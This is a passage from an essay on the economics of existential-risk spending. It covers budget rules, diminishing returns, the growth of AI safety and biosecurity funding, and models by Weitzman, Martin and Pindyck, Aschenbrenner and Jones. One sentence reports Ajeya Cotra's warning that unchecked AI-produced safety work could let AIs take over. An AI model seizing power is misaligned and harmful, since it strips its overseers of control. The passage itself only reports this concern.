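With a 10% risk and a V of $8,000 trillion, the expected loss is $800 trillion, and the rule allows spending up to $294 trillion, almost three years of world product. With a V a million times larger, it allows about three million years of world product. The limit falls below one year's output only if V is less than about $2,700 trillion, which means valuing each person now alive at under $340,000 and giving no weight to future generations. At $5,000 a life, the rule limits spending to about $1.5 trillion,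 but few people who worry about an enormous budget assume such a low V.

Gordon and Loeb exclude cases like these from their model. They assume that the loss is below some very large sum, and write that the model is "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets" or other potentially catastrophic losses. A firm can base its budget for preventing a $1 million breach on the average loss, because it will face many risks of that size. But its managers might sensibly spend more than the average loss suggests to prevent a loss that would destroy the firm. Gordon and Loeb expect the best budget to rise with this kind of caution, so 37% might no longer be the maximum even for a curve that met all their other conditions.

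The rule is still used to set cybersecurity budgets, the purpose it was designed for. Maryland Smith Research's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026) describes a new paper by Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou, which advises organisations that these budgets should generally stay below 37% of expected losses. It also lists the difficulty of estimating catastrophic losses among the problems budget-setters face. A firm's income usually far exceeds its expected loss from a breach, so it could afford to spend 37% of that loss. For a planner whose expected loss is eight years of world product, the limit would be about three years of world product, far more than the planner could spend.

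## Whether returns to risk reduction diminish, and how fast

Nobody has measured how the returns to existential risk reduction change as spending grows. People who argue about this rely on general reasons to expect later money to achieve less, on evidence from scientific research, and on the recent experience of funders whose budgets have grown several times over. Most of this suggests that returns diminish. But the funders' experience covers sums of up to a few billion dollars, while 1% of world product would be $1 trillion.

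### Why later money should buy less

Funders who can tell good projects from bad ones pay for the best first, so later money goes to worse ones. Shulman and Thornley rely on this when they predict that returns will fall steeply. The most promising measures, such as AI safety research, safer laboratories and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley think the measures that fail the test would reduce existential risk far less. They don't estimate how much less, so their prediction of a steep fall is a judgement.

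Returns diminish more slowly when funders can't tell which projects are good. Cotton-Barratt imagines a field of 100 equally useful problems, each 5% harder than the one before. If returns were logarithmic, the next unit of effort would achieve a fifth as much after 1,000 units as it did after 200. If researchers know nothing about the difficulty of the problems and work on all of them at once, the next unit achieves about a quarter as much. Their returns fall more slowly partly because they have spread effort over the hardest problems from the beginning. Funders of existential risk reduction also know little about which projects work, so their early spending may achieve less, and their returns may fall more slowly as they spend more. Cotton-Barratt doubts that the effect matters much in practice, because growing fields usually keep finding new questions.

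Skilled people are also scarce. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) names staff time as the main limit on the funder's growth and reports more promising projects than people to work on them. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to pay higher salaries to compete for top talent.

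Raising salaries can be an expensive way to get more research. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, each paid $150,000 a year, and doubling everyone's pay attracts another 200. The annual wage bill rises from $150 million to $360 million, so each extra researcher costs just over $1 million a year, seven times the original salary. A government that tried to expand the field quickly would face this problem on a large scale, and would have to train people as well as pay them. A small donor can avoid most of this problem by paying for one person to move into the field. BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation, funds such career changes with grants that generally start at $20,000.

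AI systems might ease the shortage. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI more and more in their own safety work. Money could then buy research by buying computing power, which is easier to expand than a small profession. But Cotra adds that checking everything the AIs produce slows the work down, and that people who skip this checking may give the AIs the power to take over.

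### The pathogen example

Shulman and Thornley also expect returns to fall because measures reduce each other's value. They calculate the existential risk from engineered pathogens by multiplying the chance that one infects more than 1,000 people this decade by the chance that such an outbreak goes on to cause an existential catastrophe. For illustration, they set both at 10%, which makes the total risk 1%.

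Paying biomedical researchers to work more safely would halve the chance of an outbreak, from 10% to 5%, and the wastewater network would halve the chance that an outbreak ends in catastrophe, also from 10% to 5%. Either measure alone would cut the risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. Both together would cut it to 0.25%, so whichever comes second removes only a quarter of a percentage point. A government that evaluated each measure separately and added the results would expect to eliminate the risk.

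The example shows that returns fall, but it doesn't by itself show that they fall steeply. Each measure halves the remaining risk. If further measures did the same at the same cost, the result would be the exponential curve. The later measure has half the effect it would have had alone, only because the earlier one had already removed half the risk. For its effect to fall by 90%, earlier measures would have to remove 90% of the risk.

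By Shulman and Thornley's own estimates, the loss is much smaller. They think the measures they recommend would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe killing at least five billion people by about half a percentage point over a decade, from roughly 1.85%. That leaves 73% of the risk, so a later measure would lose only about a quarter of its effect. The proportion could differ for existential catastrophes. Still, their prediction of steeply falling returns depends almost entirely on their view that the remaining measures are poor.

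Some measures reduce each other's value more than this. If two monitoring networks would detect the same outbreaks, the second adds almost nothing. Other measures do more good together. Early warning is of little use without vaccines or protective equipment, so paying for those makes the warning system more valuable. A government that funds all the measures can plan for both effects, while a small donor mainly needs to know what others have already funded.

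### The case for logarithmic returns

The best-known general argument about how fast returns diminish comes from *Prioritising under uncertainty* (Cotton-Barratt 2014), an Oxford lecture that Cotton-Barratt expanded in a series of essays. He first considers individual problems whose difficulty nobody can estimate even to the nearest power of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or precisely describing human values. He assumes that such a problem stays completely unsolved until spending reaches an unknown threshold.

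If we have little idea where the threshold is, no tenfold range of spending should seem much likelier to contain it than the next. Let x be the smallest sum that might be enough and y the largest that might be needed. For any total z between them:

chance of success by the time spending reaches z = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

Suppose finding the answer could cost anywhere from $100 million to $1 trillion, with a 25% chance that the cost falls in each of the four tenfold ranges in that span. Raising spending from $100 million to $1 billion then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, as does raising it from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Each doubling adds about 7.5 percentage points.

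Spending without success changes the odds by ruling out lower thresholds. After $1 billion without success, the threshold could still lie in any of three tenfold ranges, and the next $10 million has about a 0.14% chance of solving the problem. After $100 billion without success, that chance is about 0.004%. Spending has grown a hundredfold, but the price of a given chance of success has risen only about 33-fold, because only one tenfold range remains.

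This curve describes the returns funders should expect, given what they don't know. The actual returns would be zero until spending reached the threshold, and then success would be complete, so a government that had spent $100 billion without success couldn't conclude that it had been wrong to start. The argument also fails when we know more about the problem, for example that it may be impossible to solve, or that it has a slow but reliable solution that puts an upper limit on the cost.

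Cotton-Barratt gives some historical evidence that returns are logarithmic in fields with many separate problems, meaning that each equal step forward takes the same percentage increase in resources. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that the number of first-rate scientific discoveries grew at a steady rate while the resources devoted to science grew exponentially. The number of new drugs approved each year in the United States has followed a similar pattern. Cotton-Barratt illustrates logarithmic returns with medical research. If spending grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase buys about 0.6 months. At that rate, doubling the spending would add about 14 months.

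But a field limited by something other than money would produce the same pattern. If regulators could review only a certain number of drugs a year, approvals would stay steady however much companies spent. Cotton-Barratt says it is unclear how far the drug record reflects easy discoveries running out. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with its total number of contributors. The number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields, but with the square root in young ones. Doubling a field's size cuts the value of the next dollar by half on a logarithmic curve, but by only about 29% on a square-root curve. AI safety is a young field, so its returns may be falling slowly for now.

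Even if returns are logarithmic, we still need to know how much each doubling of spending achieves. The forum post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* takes a 10% chance of solving a problem per doubling as typical, and argues that most problems people seriously consider are within a factor of ten of that. Going from $2 billion to $1 trillion takes nine doublings, which would solve about 90% of a typical problem and 9% of one at the difficult end of the range.

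Todd guesses that the first percentage point of risk reduction would cost $10 billion and the next $100 billion or more, which also fits a logarithmic curve. If the world had already spent about $1 billion, the first point would bring the total to $11 billion and the next would bring it to $111 billion, roughly a tenfold increase each time. He also guesses that later donations would do 10 to 100 times less good than the first billion. This fits too, because on a logarithmic curve the good done by an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending, so it falls by a factor of 10 to 100 as the total grows from $1 billion to between $10 billion and $100 billion.

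In the forum discussion where he gave these figures, Todd said his best guess was that returns are logarithmic throughout, except perhaps for a short period of rising returns up to the first $100 million or the first 100 people. David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed the world after a nuclear war, also found logarithmic returns reasonable, but in his own cost estimates he had assumed them only for roughly the first $3 billion spent on AI safety and the first few hundred million dollars spent on measures such as emergency food production. Neither had data on existential risk, so their agreement shows mainly that both had adopted the general rule.

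Cotton-Barratt's argument is about problems solved. If measures work as they do in the pathogen example, each solved problem removes a share of the remaining risk, not a fixed amount. He uses a similar combination to explain why manufacturing costs tend to fall by a fixed percentage each time production doubles: the number of improvements grows logarithmically, and each cuts the remaining cost by a certain proportion.

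If existential risk behaved the same way, each doubling of total spending would remove a constant share of the remaining risk, which is a power-law curve. How fast returns diminish would depend on that share. If each doubling removes half the remaining risk, the price of reducing risk by another basis point quadruples each time. If each removes a tenth, the price rises by a factor of about 2.2, close to the factor of 2 on a logarithmic curve. In that second case, nine doublings would reduce Ord's one-in-six risk to about 6.5%. The next basis point would cost roughly 1,300 times what it did at the start, but a planner who valued survival highly enough would still pay for it.

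### What happened as funding grew

AI safety funding has grown fast enough since 2024 to offer a partial test of whether returns diminish. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), published by Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants, gives the following estimates.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
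| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |
| Total | about $566 million | about $1.85 billion |

The totals count some money twice, because some funders give through others. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is uncertain, since by November 2026 it hadn't published a list of its AI grants. The Next Web (2026) reports that the foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion across all its programmes that year. The two totals add up to about $2.4 billion, so funders will soon have spent more than the $3 billion over which Denkenberger assumed logarithmic returns, if they haven't already.

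Biosecurity gets much less from philanthropists. Coefficient Giving committed $30 million to it in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about 86% of its 2025 money to AI and 7% to biosecurity. Governments spend more on it. Shulman and Thornley put U.S. biosecurity spending at about $3 billion in 2019, with little growth since, and they think much of it is badly suited to the most extreme threats. Adding that $3 billion to the 2026 total for AI safety gives about $5 billion, or 0.005% of world product.

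Companies and governments also fund some AI safety work together. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million from backers that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The chipmaker NVIDIA has promised $250 million worth of computing power over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. These figures exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

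Coefficient's experience so far gives little sign of steeply falling returns. Its commitments to AI safety, security and training rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects them to exceed $1 billion in 2026. One of its grantmakers, Julian Hazell, wrote that when its technical safety team tripled and the team's grants grew from $40 million to over $140 million in a year, the good done per dollar stayed about the same. If returns had been logarithmic in yearly spending, the last dollar would have done less than a third as much good as the last dollar did a year earlier.

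This is weak evidence, because Coefficient was judging its own grants and can't measure how much risk they removed. It had also been leaving good projects unfunded for lack of staff. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, writes that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money usually sits in an account for another year. New staff working through a backlog can triple spending without any fall in quality, but only until the backlog is gone.

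A commenter who had evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this puzzling, and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that an organisation in this position may want funders other than Coefficient, may have only recently found a use for more money, may be waiting for Coefficient to review it, or may be able to do some good with the money but not enough to meet Coefficient's bar for funding. Only the last of these is evidence of diminishing returns, because the others are delays that more staff or more funders could shorten.

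Funders have also grown by making larger grants. Manifund counts 189 grants in 2025 from Coefficient's main AI fund, averaging $1.7 million. The 75 that Coefficient had published for 2026 by November averaged $3.2 million, even though its public list leaves out the largest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend at most $28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million. It made about 30% more grants than in 2025, and the average grant was about 40% larger. Large grants take less staff time per dollar, but nobody yet knows whether an organisation's second $10 million does as much good as its first.

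Small projects can use only a little more money. The fund grantmaking.ai received 581 applications in 2026. Its reviewers endorsed 91, and it gave 33 of them about $30,000 each. Grants of the same size to the other 58 endorsed projects would have cost under $2 million. A small donor could have funded several of them, but all 58 would have used only a tiny part of what a government could spend.

In global health, where funders can measure results, funding bars give more direct evidence. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) reports that Coefficient lowered its bar in 2026 from 2,000 times its benchmark to 1,000 times, and that GiveWell lowered its own from 8 times to 6. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith 2026) reports that Coefficient's total giving roughly doubled over the same period. If returns are logarithmic, doubling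 spending halves the value of the last dollar, which matches the change in Coefficient's bar. But funders also set bars according to the money they expect in future years, and much of Coefficient's increase was a single $1 billion gift.

Much more money may be coming. Muehlhauser writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that if Anthropic and OpenAI go public, new giving to all causes could reach about $40 billion a year. These figures don't measure how much the field could spend well. Coefficient's AI safety spending has doubled fewer than three times since 2024, and the field's spending would have to double another nine times to reach 1% of world product, with far less spare capacity to draw on.

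For small donors, the funding gaps that large funders leave matter more than how fast returns diminish overall. Coefficient has estimated that the projects it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar its main funder spends on AI safety, because they include work that it can't easily support, such as political advocacy. These gaps matter less to a government, because a large budget would fill them almost immediately.

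### When returns rise

In a very new field, early money can make later money more useful. One commenter on the tractability post had studied how people could adapt to extreme heat and couldn't find any organisation to fund. Someone has to pay to set up organisations before a larger donor can fund them. Coefficient also argues for spending faster now because organisations need time to hire and plan, which makes money today worth more to them than money in two years. Coefficient helped start the AI safety group Redwood Research and recently recommended more than $70 million for it over two years.

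A small donor can do a lot of good at this stage, but only if larger donors follow. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a foundation financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed after some people had left their jobs expecting grants. More people then competed for the remaining money. A government can reduce this danger by committing funds for several years.

Other projects achieve almost nothing below a certain size. In the same discussion, the example was COVID vaccines. Raising total spending from $1 million to $2 million would have made almost no difference, because neither sum could pay for distributing vaccines to billions of people. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have helped a great deal. The wastewater network would cost about $18 billion to set up across the United States and $10 billion a year to run, according to Shulman and Thornley. A small donor can pay for a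 design or a pilot, which is valuable if it persuades a government to build the rest.

Spreading money across different kinds of defence also slows the decline in returns. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (Howes, 2021) describes a model that Cotton-Barratt developed with Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg. In the model, a disaster must begin, then spread, and then kill everyone who is left, and the chance of extinction is the product of the chances of each stage. Cotton-Barratt explains in *Owen Cotton-Barratt on epistemic systems & layers of defence* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) that halving the chance of any stage therefore halves the chance of extinction. If people have worked hard to keep dangerous pathogens away from terrorists but have done little to slow an engineered pandemic, he says, reducing risk at the neglected stage is probably cheaper.

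Spreading spending across stages can save a lot of money. Suppose the first halving of risk at each stage costs $1 billion, and each further halving there costs twice as much as the last. Six halvings at one stage would cost $63 billion, while two halvings at each of three stages would reduce the risk by the same factor of 64 for $9 billion. A government can spread its budget this way, and a small donor can look for a stage that others have ignored, such as helping survivors feed themselves. Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities estimated very roughly that showing how to expand food production quickly in a nuclear winter would cost $260 million per basis point of risk reduction, though she was only about 70% confident that the figure lay between $2.2 million and $2.7 billion.

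Returns rise when a danger can take any of several routes. If terrorists could get the same pathogen from either of two laboratories, securing one would achieve little until someone secured the other.

Returns to risk reduction can also rise when a catastrophe could happen on many separate occasions. Suppose there will be 100 separate attempts to cause a catastrophe, each with a 10% chance of success, and each round of spending halves that chance.

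| Chance that each attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one succeeds | Percentage points removed by the latest halving |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.997% | |
| 5% | 99.4% | 0.6 |
| 2.5% | 92.0% | 7.4 |
| 1.25% | 71.6% | 20.5 |
| 0.625% | 46.6% | 25.0 |
| 0.3125% | 26.9% | 19.7 |

The first halving makes almost no difference, the fourth achieves the most, and returns diminish after that. Ord's estimate of one in six would put humanity already past the point where returns start to fall. Someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain should expect the first round of spending to achieve little and the next few to achieve much more. In that case, a small donation would do little unless others paid for the later rounds. A government that could afford only the first round might do better to spend the money elsewhere.

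## What the spending takes from the rest of the economy

The best budget depends on what the money would otherwise have bought, as well as on the returns curve. To measure that loss, economists usually use a utility function, which converts a person's consumption, c, into a measure of wellbeing:

utility = c^(1−θ) ÷ (1 − θ)

The value of an extra dollar is the slope of this function, c^(−θ), so a higher θ means that the value rises faster as people get poorer. If θ is 2, a common choice, an extra dollar is worth four times as much when everyone's consumption is halved, and 100 times as much when it is cut to a tenth.

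### How far this limits the budget

Suppose a planner must pay for everything in one year from a world product of $100 trillion, or $12,500 for each of eight billion people. If every dollar taken from consumption reduced welfare by the same amount, the planner would pay up to V ÷ 10,000 for a basis point of risk reduction. With θ = 2, that maximum is multiplied by the square of the share of consumption people still have. After spending half of world product, the planner should therefore pay at most a quarter as much for the next basis point.

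The table applies this to the three returns curves that start at $1 billion per basis point.

| Returns curve | V = $8,000 trillion, constant cost | With θ = 2 | V = $8 billion trillion, constant cost | With θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $6.7 trillion | $6.5 trillion | $20.5 trillion | $20.1 trillion |
| Power law | $27 trillion | $21 trillion | $28,000 trillion | $99.6 trillion |
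| Logarithmic | $8 trillion | $6.9 trillion | $8 million trillion | $99.6 trillion |

On the exponential curve, the adjustment hardly matters, because the rising price of risk reduction has already led the planner to stop spending. On the other two curves, it keeps the budget just below world product at the higher V, leaving each person about $45 to live on for the year. Spreading the cost over ten years doesn't help much, since on the power-law curve the planner would still take about 97% of world product every year.

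The same arithmetic applies to a cost-effectiveness ratio. If a dollar does 10,000 times as much good on risk reduction as in ordinary consumption, and returns don't diminish, the planner should cut consumption until losing another dollar of it would do 10,000 times as much harm as it does now. With θ = 2, that means cutting consumption to a hundredth of its current level, and even with θ = 4, to a tenth. The effect is small for small budgets. With θ = 2, spending 1% of world product makes the loss of another dollar of consumption only 2% more harmful.

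### The dismal theorem

Economists encountered an older form of this puzzle in the debate about climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved that, under certain conditions, society should be willing to give up almost all its present consumption for a little more security in the future. He called this result the dismal theorem.

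Past observations contain a lot of information about likely outcomes but very little about extreme ones. Even if future consumption follows a bell curve (on a logarithmic scale), people have to estimate the curve's width, and it might be much wider than they think. Allowing for this gives a forecast with a fat tail, in which the chance of an extreme outcome falls more slowly than exponentially as the outcome gets worse. The value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman showed that this value rises faster than the probability falls, so the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite.

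To get a finite answer, Weitzman gave the end of civilisation a finite cost, λ, measured as a multiple of consumption. With θ = 2, his formulas imply that the share of consumption worth giving up to eliminate a probability q of that catastrophe is:

share = qλ ÷ (1 + qλ)

If the chance of catastrophe is 0.5% and λ is 1,000, qλ is 5 and the share is five-sixths, or about 83%. Multiplying the probability by the loss without allowing for diminishing utility would give five times total consumption. If λ is 100, which Weitzman considers a rough value for one person's life, the share is 33%. If λ is a million, it is 99.98%.

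In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) objects to Weitzman's original assumption that a dollar becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. Under that assumption, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of an impact were one in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus points out that real societies tolerate tiny risks of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive.

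Nordhaus also doubted that the tail is fat enough to make the expected value of a dollar infinite. In his simplified version, this requires θ to be at least one more than a number that measures how quickly large losses become rare. He estimated that number from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Most of his estimates were between about 2.3 and 4.5, and with a value of 3, θ would have to be at least 4. This is useful evidence about wars and depressions, but weaker evidence about extinction, because no country in the data lost its entire population.

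He also objects that the theorem doesn't model the effects of any policy, which matters more directly for budgets. The worst outcomes may make the expected loss infinite, but if nothing can prevent them, they give no one a reason to spend more. A planner needs to know how much the spending would reduce the probability of those outcomes.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, kept the fat tail but capped the value of a dollar. He compared two warming forecasts that each give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 20°C is 0.0045% in the thin-tailed forecast and 1.7% in the fat-tailed one. Without the cap, a dollar's expected value in his simple model is 13 times its no-warming value under the thin-tailed forecast and infinite under the fat-tailed one. In one example, he capped the value at 512 times its no-warming level, reached at 15°C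 of warming. The expected value under the fat-tailed forecast is then about 23 times the no-warming value.

That limit makes the theorem's conclusion much less extreme, but Pindyck accepts that the limit could be a large multiple of the value of a statistical life, because a catastrophe might also prevent future generations from existing. If the limit in the example were 1,000 times higher, the expected value would be about 12,700. Weitzman had expected this kind of reply and argued that removing the infinity leaves an answer that depends on a large number nobody knows how to choose. Counting 10^18 future lives amounts to choosing a very large value for that number.

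Weitzman thought the theorem supported more caution about emissions, but he said he didn't know how much more, and he didn't recommend giving up nearly everything. Nordhaus concluded in the published version of his reply, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), that no universal rule determines when ordinary cost-benefit analysis applies.

### Several catastrophes and one income

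A society that faces several dangers has to pay for all its protection from the same income. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that funding every project whose benefit exceeds its cost can then be a mistake.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen later unless prevented, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption now and later. Consumption starts at 1, θ is 2, and nobody discounts the future.

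If only one catastrophe threatened, society would pay up to 33% of its consumption to prevent it. With two, it would pay up to 40% to prevent either one alone, because the other will leave people poorer and make each remaining dollar more valuable. Both projects therefore seem worth funding when an analyst examines them separately. With θ = 2, utility in each period is −1 ÷ c, so the total for each choice is easy to check:

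| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Society does best to prevent only one of the two catastrophes. After paying for the first project, it would give up at most 33% of what it has left for the second, which costs 35%. It would pay at most 60% to prevent both, although the most it would pay to prevent each one alone adds up to 80%.

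Choosing the best project first and then the next best can miss the best combination. Martin and Pindyck imagine three catastrophes. Preventing the first would cost a third of consumption, and society would be willing to pay half. Preventing each of the other two would cost 20%, and society would be willing to pay 37.5%. Preventing the first is the best single choice, but the best combination is to prevent the other two and not the first.

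Martin and Pindyck also try rough figures for seven dangers: a very deadly virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Preventing each one is worth more than it costs when considered on its own. But with θ = 2, society should prevent all of them except climate change and earthquakes. With θ = 4, it should prevent climate change but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Martin and Pindyck call these figures speculative, and the choice of which dangers to prevent depends heavily on θ.

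Their model covers disasters that reduce consumption and can happen repeatedly, so only part of it applies to extinction. The costs still compound, but the benefits can reinforce each other. Suppose AI and engineered pandemics each have an independent 10% chance of ending humanity. Eliminating one risk raises the chance of survival from 81% to 90%, and eliminating the other raises it to 100%. The second project adds more than the first, although society is poorer by then because it has already paid for the first.

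Competition between projects for the same income matters only when the projects are large or when there are many small ones. A programme that costs 0.2% of one year's world output leaves almost as much money for the others.

### Why richer societies might spend a larger share

Because extra consumption matters less the more people already have, large budgets are painful now but become easier to justify as people get richer. In a 2007 model of health spending, the economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones found that extra years of life become more valuable relative to extra consumption as incomes grow. A rich person would usually get more out of living longer than out of buying a third car.

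To compare life with consumption, the model adds a constant to the utility function for the value of being alive. With θ = 2, utility becomes a − 1/c. Suppose a year of life is now worth four times a year's consumption, which makes a equal to 5 when consumption is 1. The value of a year of life then changes like this:

| Consumption | Value of a year of life, in years of that consumption | Value in years of today's consumption |
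|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 |
| 4 | 19 | 76 |

In this example, a society that became four times richer would value survival 19 times as much in money. If consumption instead fell permanently to a fifth of today's level, a year of life would be worth nothing. A planner who imposed a permanent sacrifice would therefore lower V as well as paying to protect it. A short sacrifice would avoid most of this loss because later generations would live normally.

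Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, applies the idea to humanity as a whole, in a paper he later developed with the economist Philip Trammell. In his model, the risk of catastrophe at any moment is:

risk = constant × C^ε ÷ H^β

Here C is total consumption, H is total spending on safety, ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and β measures how strongly safety spending lowers it. If ε is larger than β, doubling both consumption and safety spending increases the risk.

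If ε is no larger than β and θ is high enough, the best share of workers and scientists producing consumption goods falls towards zero. This happens even if people care little about the distant future, because they value their own lives more as they get richer. Consumption still grows, though more slowly than it could. An economy ten times as large as today's could devote 80% of its output to safety and still consume twice as much as we do, so spending that share would be a much smaller sacrifice for that society than for ours.

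The share of the economy spent on safety doesn't have to rise. If safety spending is very effective and the value of extra consumption falls slowly, the best share shrinks towards zero, because risk falls fast even as the share shrinks. If consumption raises risk moderately more strongly than safety spending lowers it (ε moderately larger than β), risk can rise at first and fall later, once people are rich enough to spend heavily on safety. If consumption raises risk too strongly and returns to research diminish too fast, catastrophe eventually becomes unavoidable.

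In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) points to several trends that fit this "pivot to safety". Health has taken a growing share of both total spending and research, and the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules in the United States has risen sharply since 1970. He describes the evidence as correlational, and it is mostly about benefits that people can buy for themselves or that governments can provide within a country. A country that pays to prevent a global catastrophe gives most of the benefit to foreigners, so rising health spending doesn't show that governments will spend more on existential risk.

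### When more spending makes humanity less safe

Very large budgets could also increase existential risk. If the world spent 99.6% of its output on risk reduction, people would be too poor to eat or run laboratories. Well before that point, heavy taxes could slow growth, bring down governments or start wars, and leave humanity less able to respond to a new threat.

This limits spending however high V is. Raising V always strengthens the case for giving up consumption to reduce risk, but it also strengthens the case against any spending that would increase total risk. As V rises, the best budget therefore approaches the one that minimises total risk. That budget could be far below the planner's entire income, though nobody knows how far.

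Aschenbrenner's model gives one reason to worry about slowing growth. If humanity will spend heavily on safety once it is rich enough, stagnation prolongs the dangerous period before then. Suppose the existential risk is 0.1% a year until income per person doubles. At 2% growth, that takes 35 years and the total risk is about 3.4%. At 1% growth, it takes 70 years and the total risk is about 6.8%. A safety programme that cut growth from 2% to 1% would have to reduce the total risk by more than 3 percentage points to make up for the delay.

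That example keeps the yearly risk the same at both growth rates, but in Aschenbrenner's model faster growth raises that risk at first. Moving workers from consumption to safety is also different from making the whole economy stagnate, because lower consumption itself reduces risk in his model. The danger comes mainly from budgets that take money from education, investment and research, which future safety work will need.

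### Saving, waiting and impatience

Enormous recommended sacrifices are familiar from the theory of optimal saving, which began with a 1928 paper by the Cambridge philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey. A planner who cares about future people has a reason to invest more now so that they can consume more later. In a simple model where capital always earns the same return, the best share of income to save is:

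share saved = (return − discount rate) ÷ (θ × return)

With a 4% return, a discount rate of 0.1% and θ = 1, the planner should save 97.5% of income. Weitzman notes that the 2007 *Stern Review* on climate change also used a discount rate near zero and a θ of 1. Raising θ to 2 lowers the share to 49%, and also raising the discount rate to 2% lowers it to 25%.

If returns diminish, so that each addition to the capital stock yields less than the one before, saving nearly everything is no longer best. In the standard growth model, where capital earns about a third of income, the best long-run saving rate is at most about a third, even without discounting future welfare. So when a model implies a startling sacrifice, the mistake may be its assumption of constant returns rather than its concern for future people.

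Growth also gives the planner a reason to wait. If consumption grows by 2% a year, people will be twice as rich in 35 years, and with θ = 2, taking a dollar from them then will hurt a quarter as much as taking one now. Delaying a project by a year therefore saves about 4% of its cost, or $40 billion for a $1 trillion project.

But humanity has to live with the risk during the delay. If V is $8,000 trillion, waiting is worthwhile only if the project would have removed less than 0.05 basis points of risk in that year. A higher V lowers this threshold. Waiting makes more sense for a danger that can't arrive for decades, or for research that will soon become much cheaper.

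Most people are less patient than this planner, and Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that extinction risk makes them even less patient. Someone who may die before benefiting from an investment has a reason to consume now. Caring about descendants partly offsets this reason, because a person's children may benefit instead. Extinction would kill the children too, so caring about them does not offset the impatience caused by extinction risk.

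In the model, m is a person's yearly chance of dying if humanity survives, and M is the yearly chance of extinction. A purely selfish person multiplies the value of a benefit by (1 − m)(1 − M) for each year it is delayed. In a family that stays the same size and cares equally about every generation, births offset deaths, so the yearly factor is just 1 − M. For this family, a benefit 50 years away keeps about 90% of its value if M is 0.2% and about 61% if M is 1%.

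Growiec and Prettner conclude from their model that acknowledging a greater danger can weaken the incentive to prevent it. This effect is probably small for ordinary people. They cite a meta-analysis in which participants in experiments discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, and adding even one percentage point to that rate for extinction risk would change little. The effect matters much more for a planner who has no other reason to discount the future.

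They allow an exception for an intervention that people believe will lower the risk, since lower risk would also make them more patient. The effect depends on the size of the cut. If a programme permanently lowered the yearly risk from 1% to 0.9%, a benefit 50 years away would keep about 64% of its value instead of 61%. If it lowered the risk to 0.1%, the benefit would keep about 95%.

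## Economic models of the share of GDP to spend

A few economists have calculated what share of its GDP a country should spend by combining the value of life, the size of the risk and how the risk falls as spending rises. In the best-known paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones of Stanford calculates a share of 15.8% a year for ten years in his main scenario. Like Shulman and Thornley, Jones gets a large figure while counting only people already alive.

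### The Covid comparison

Jones starts from the pandemic, when the United States lost about 4% of GDP as people and businesses cut back their activity in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. If avoiding a 0.3% risk was worth 4% of GDP, avoiding a larger risk should be worth at least as much.

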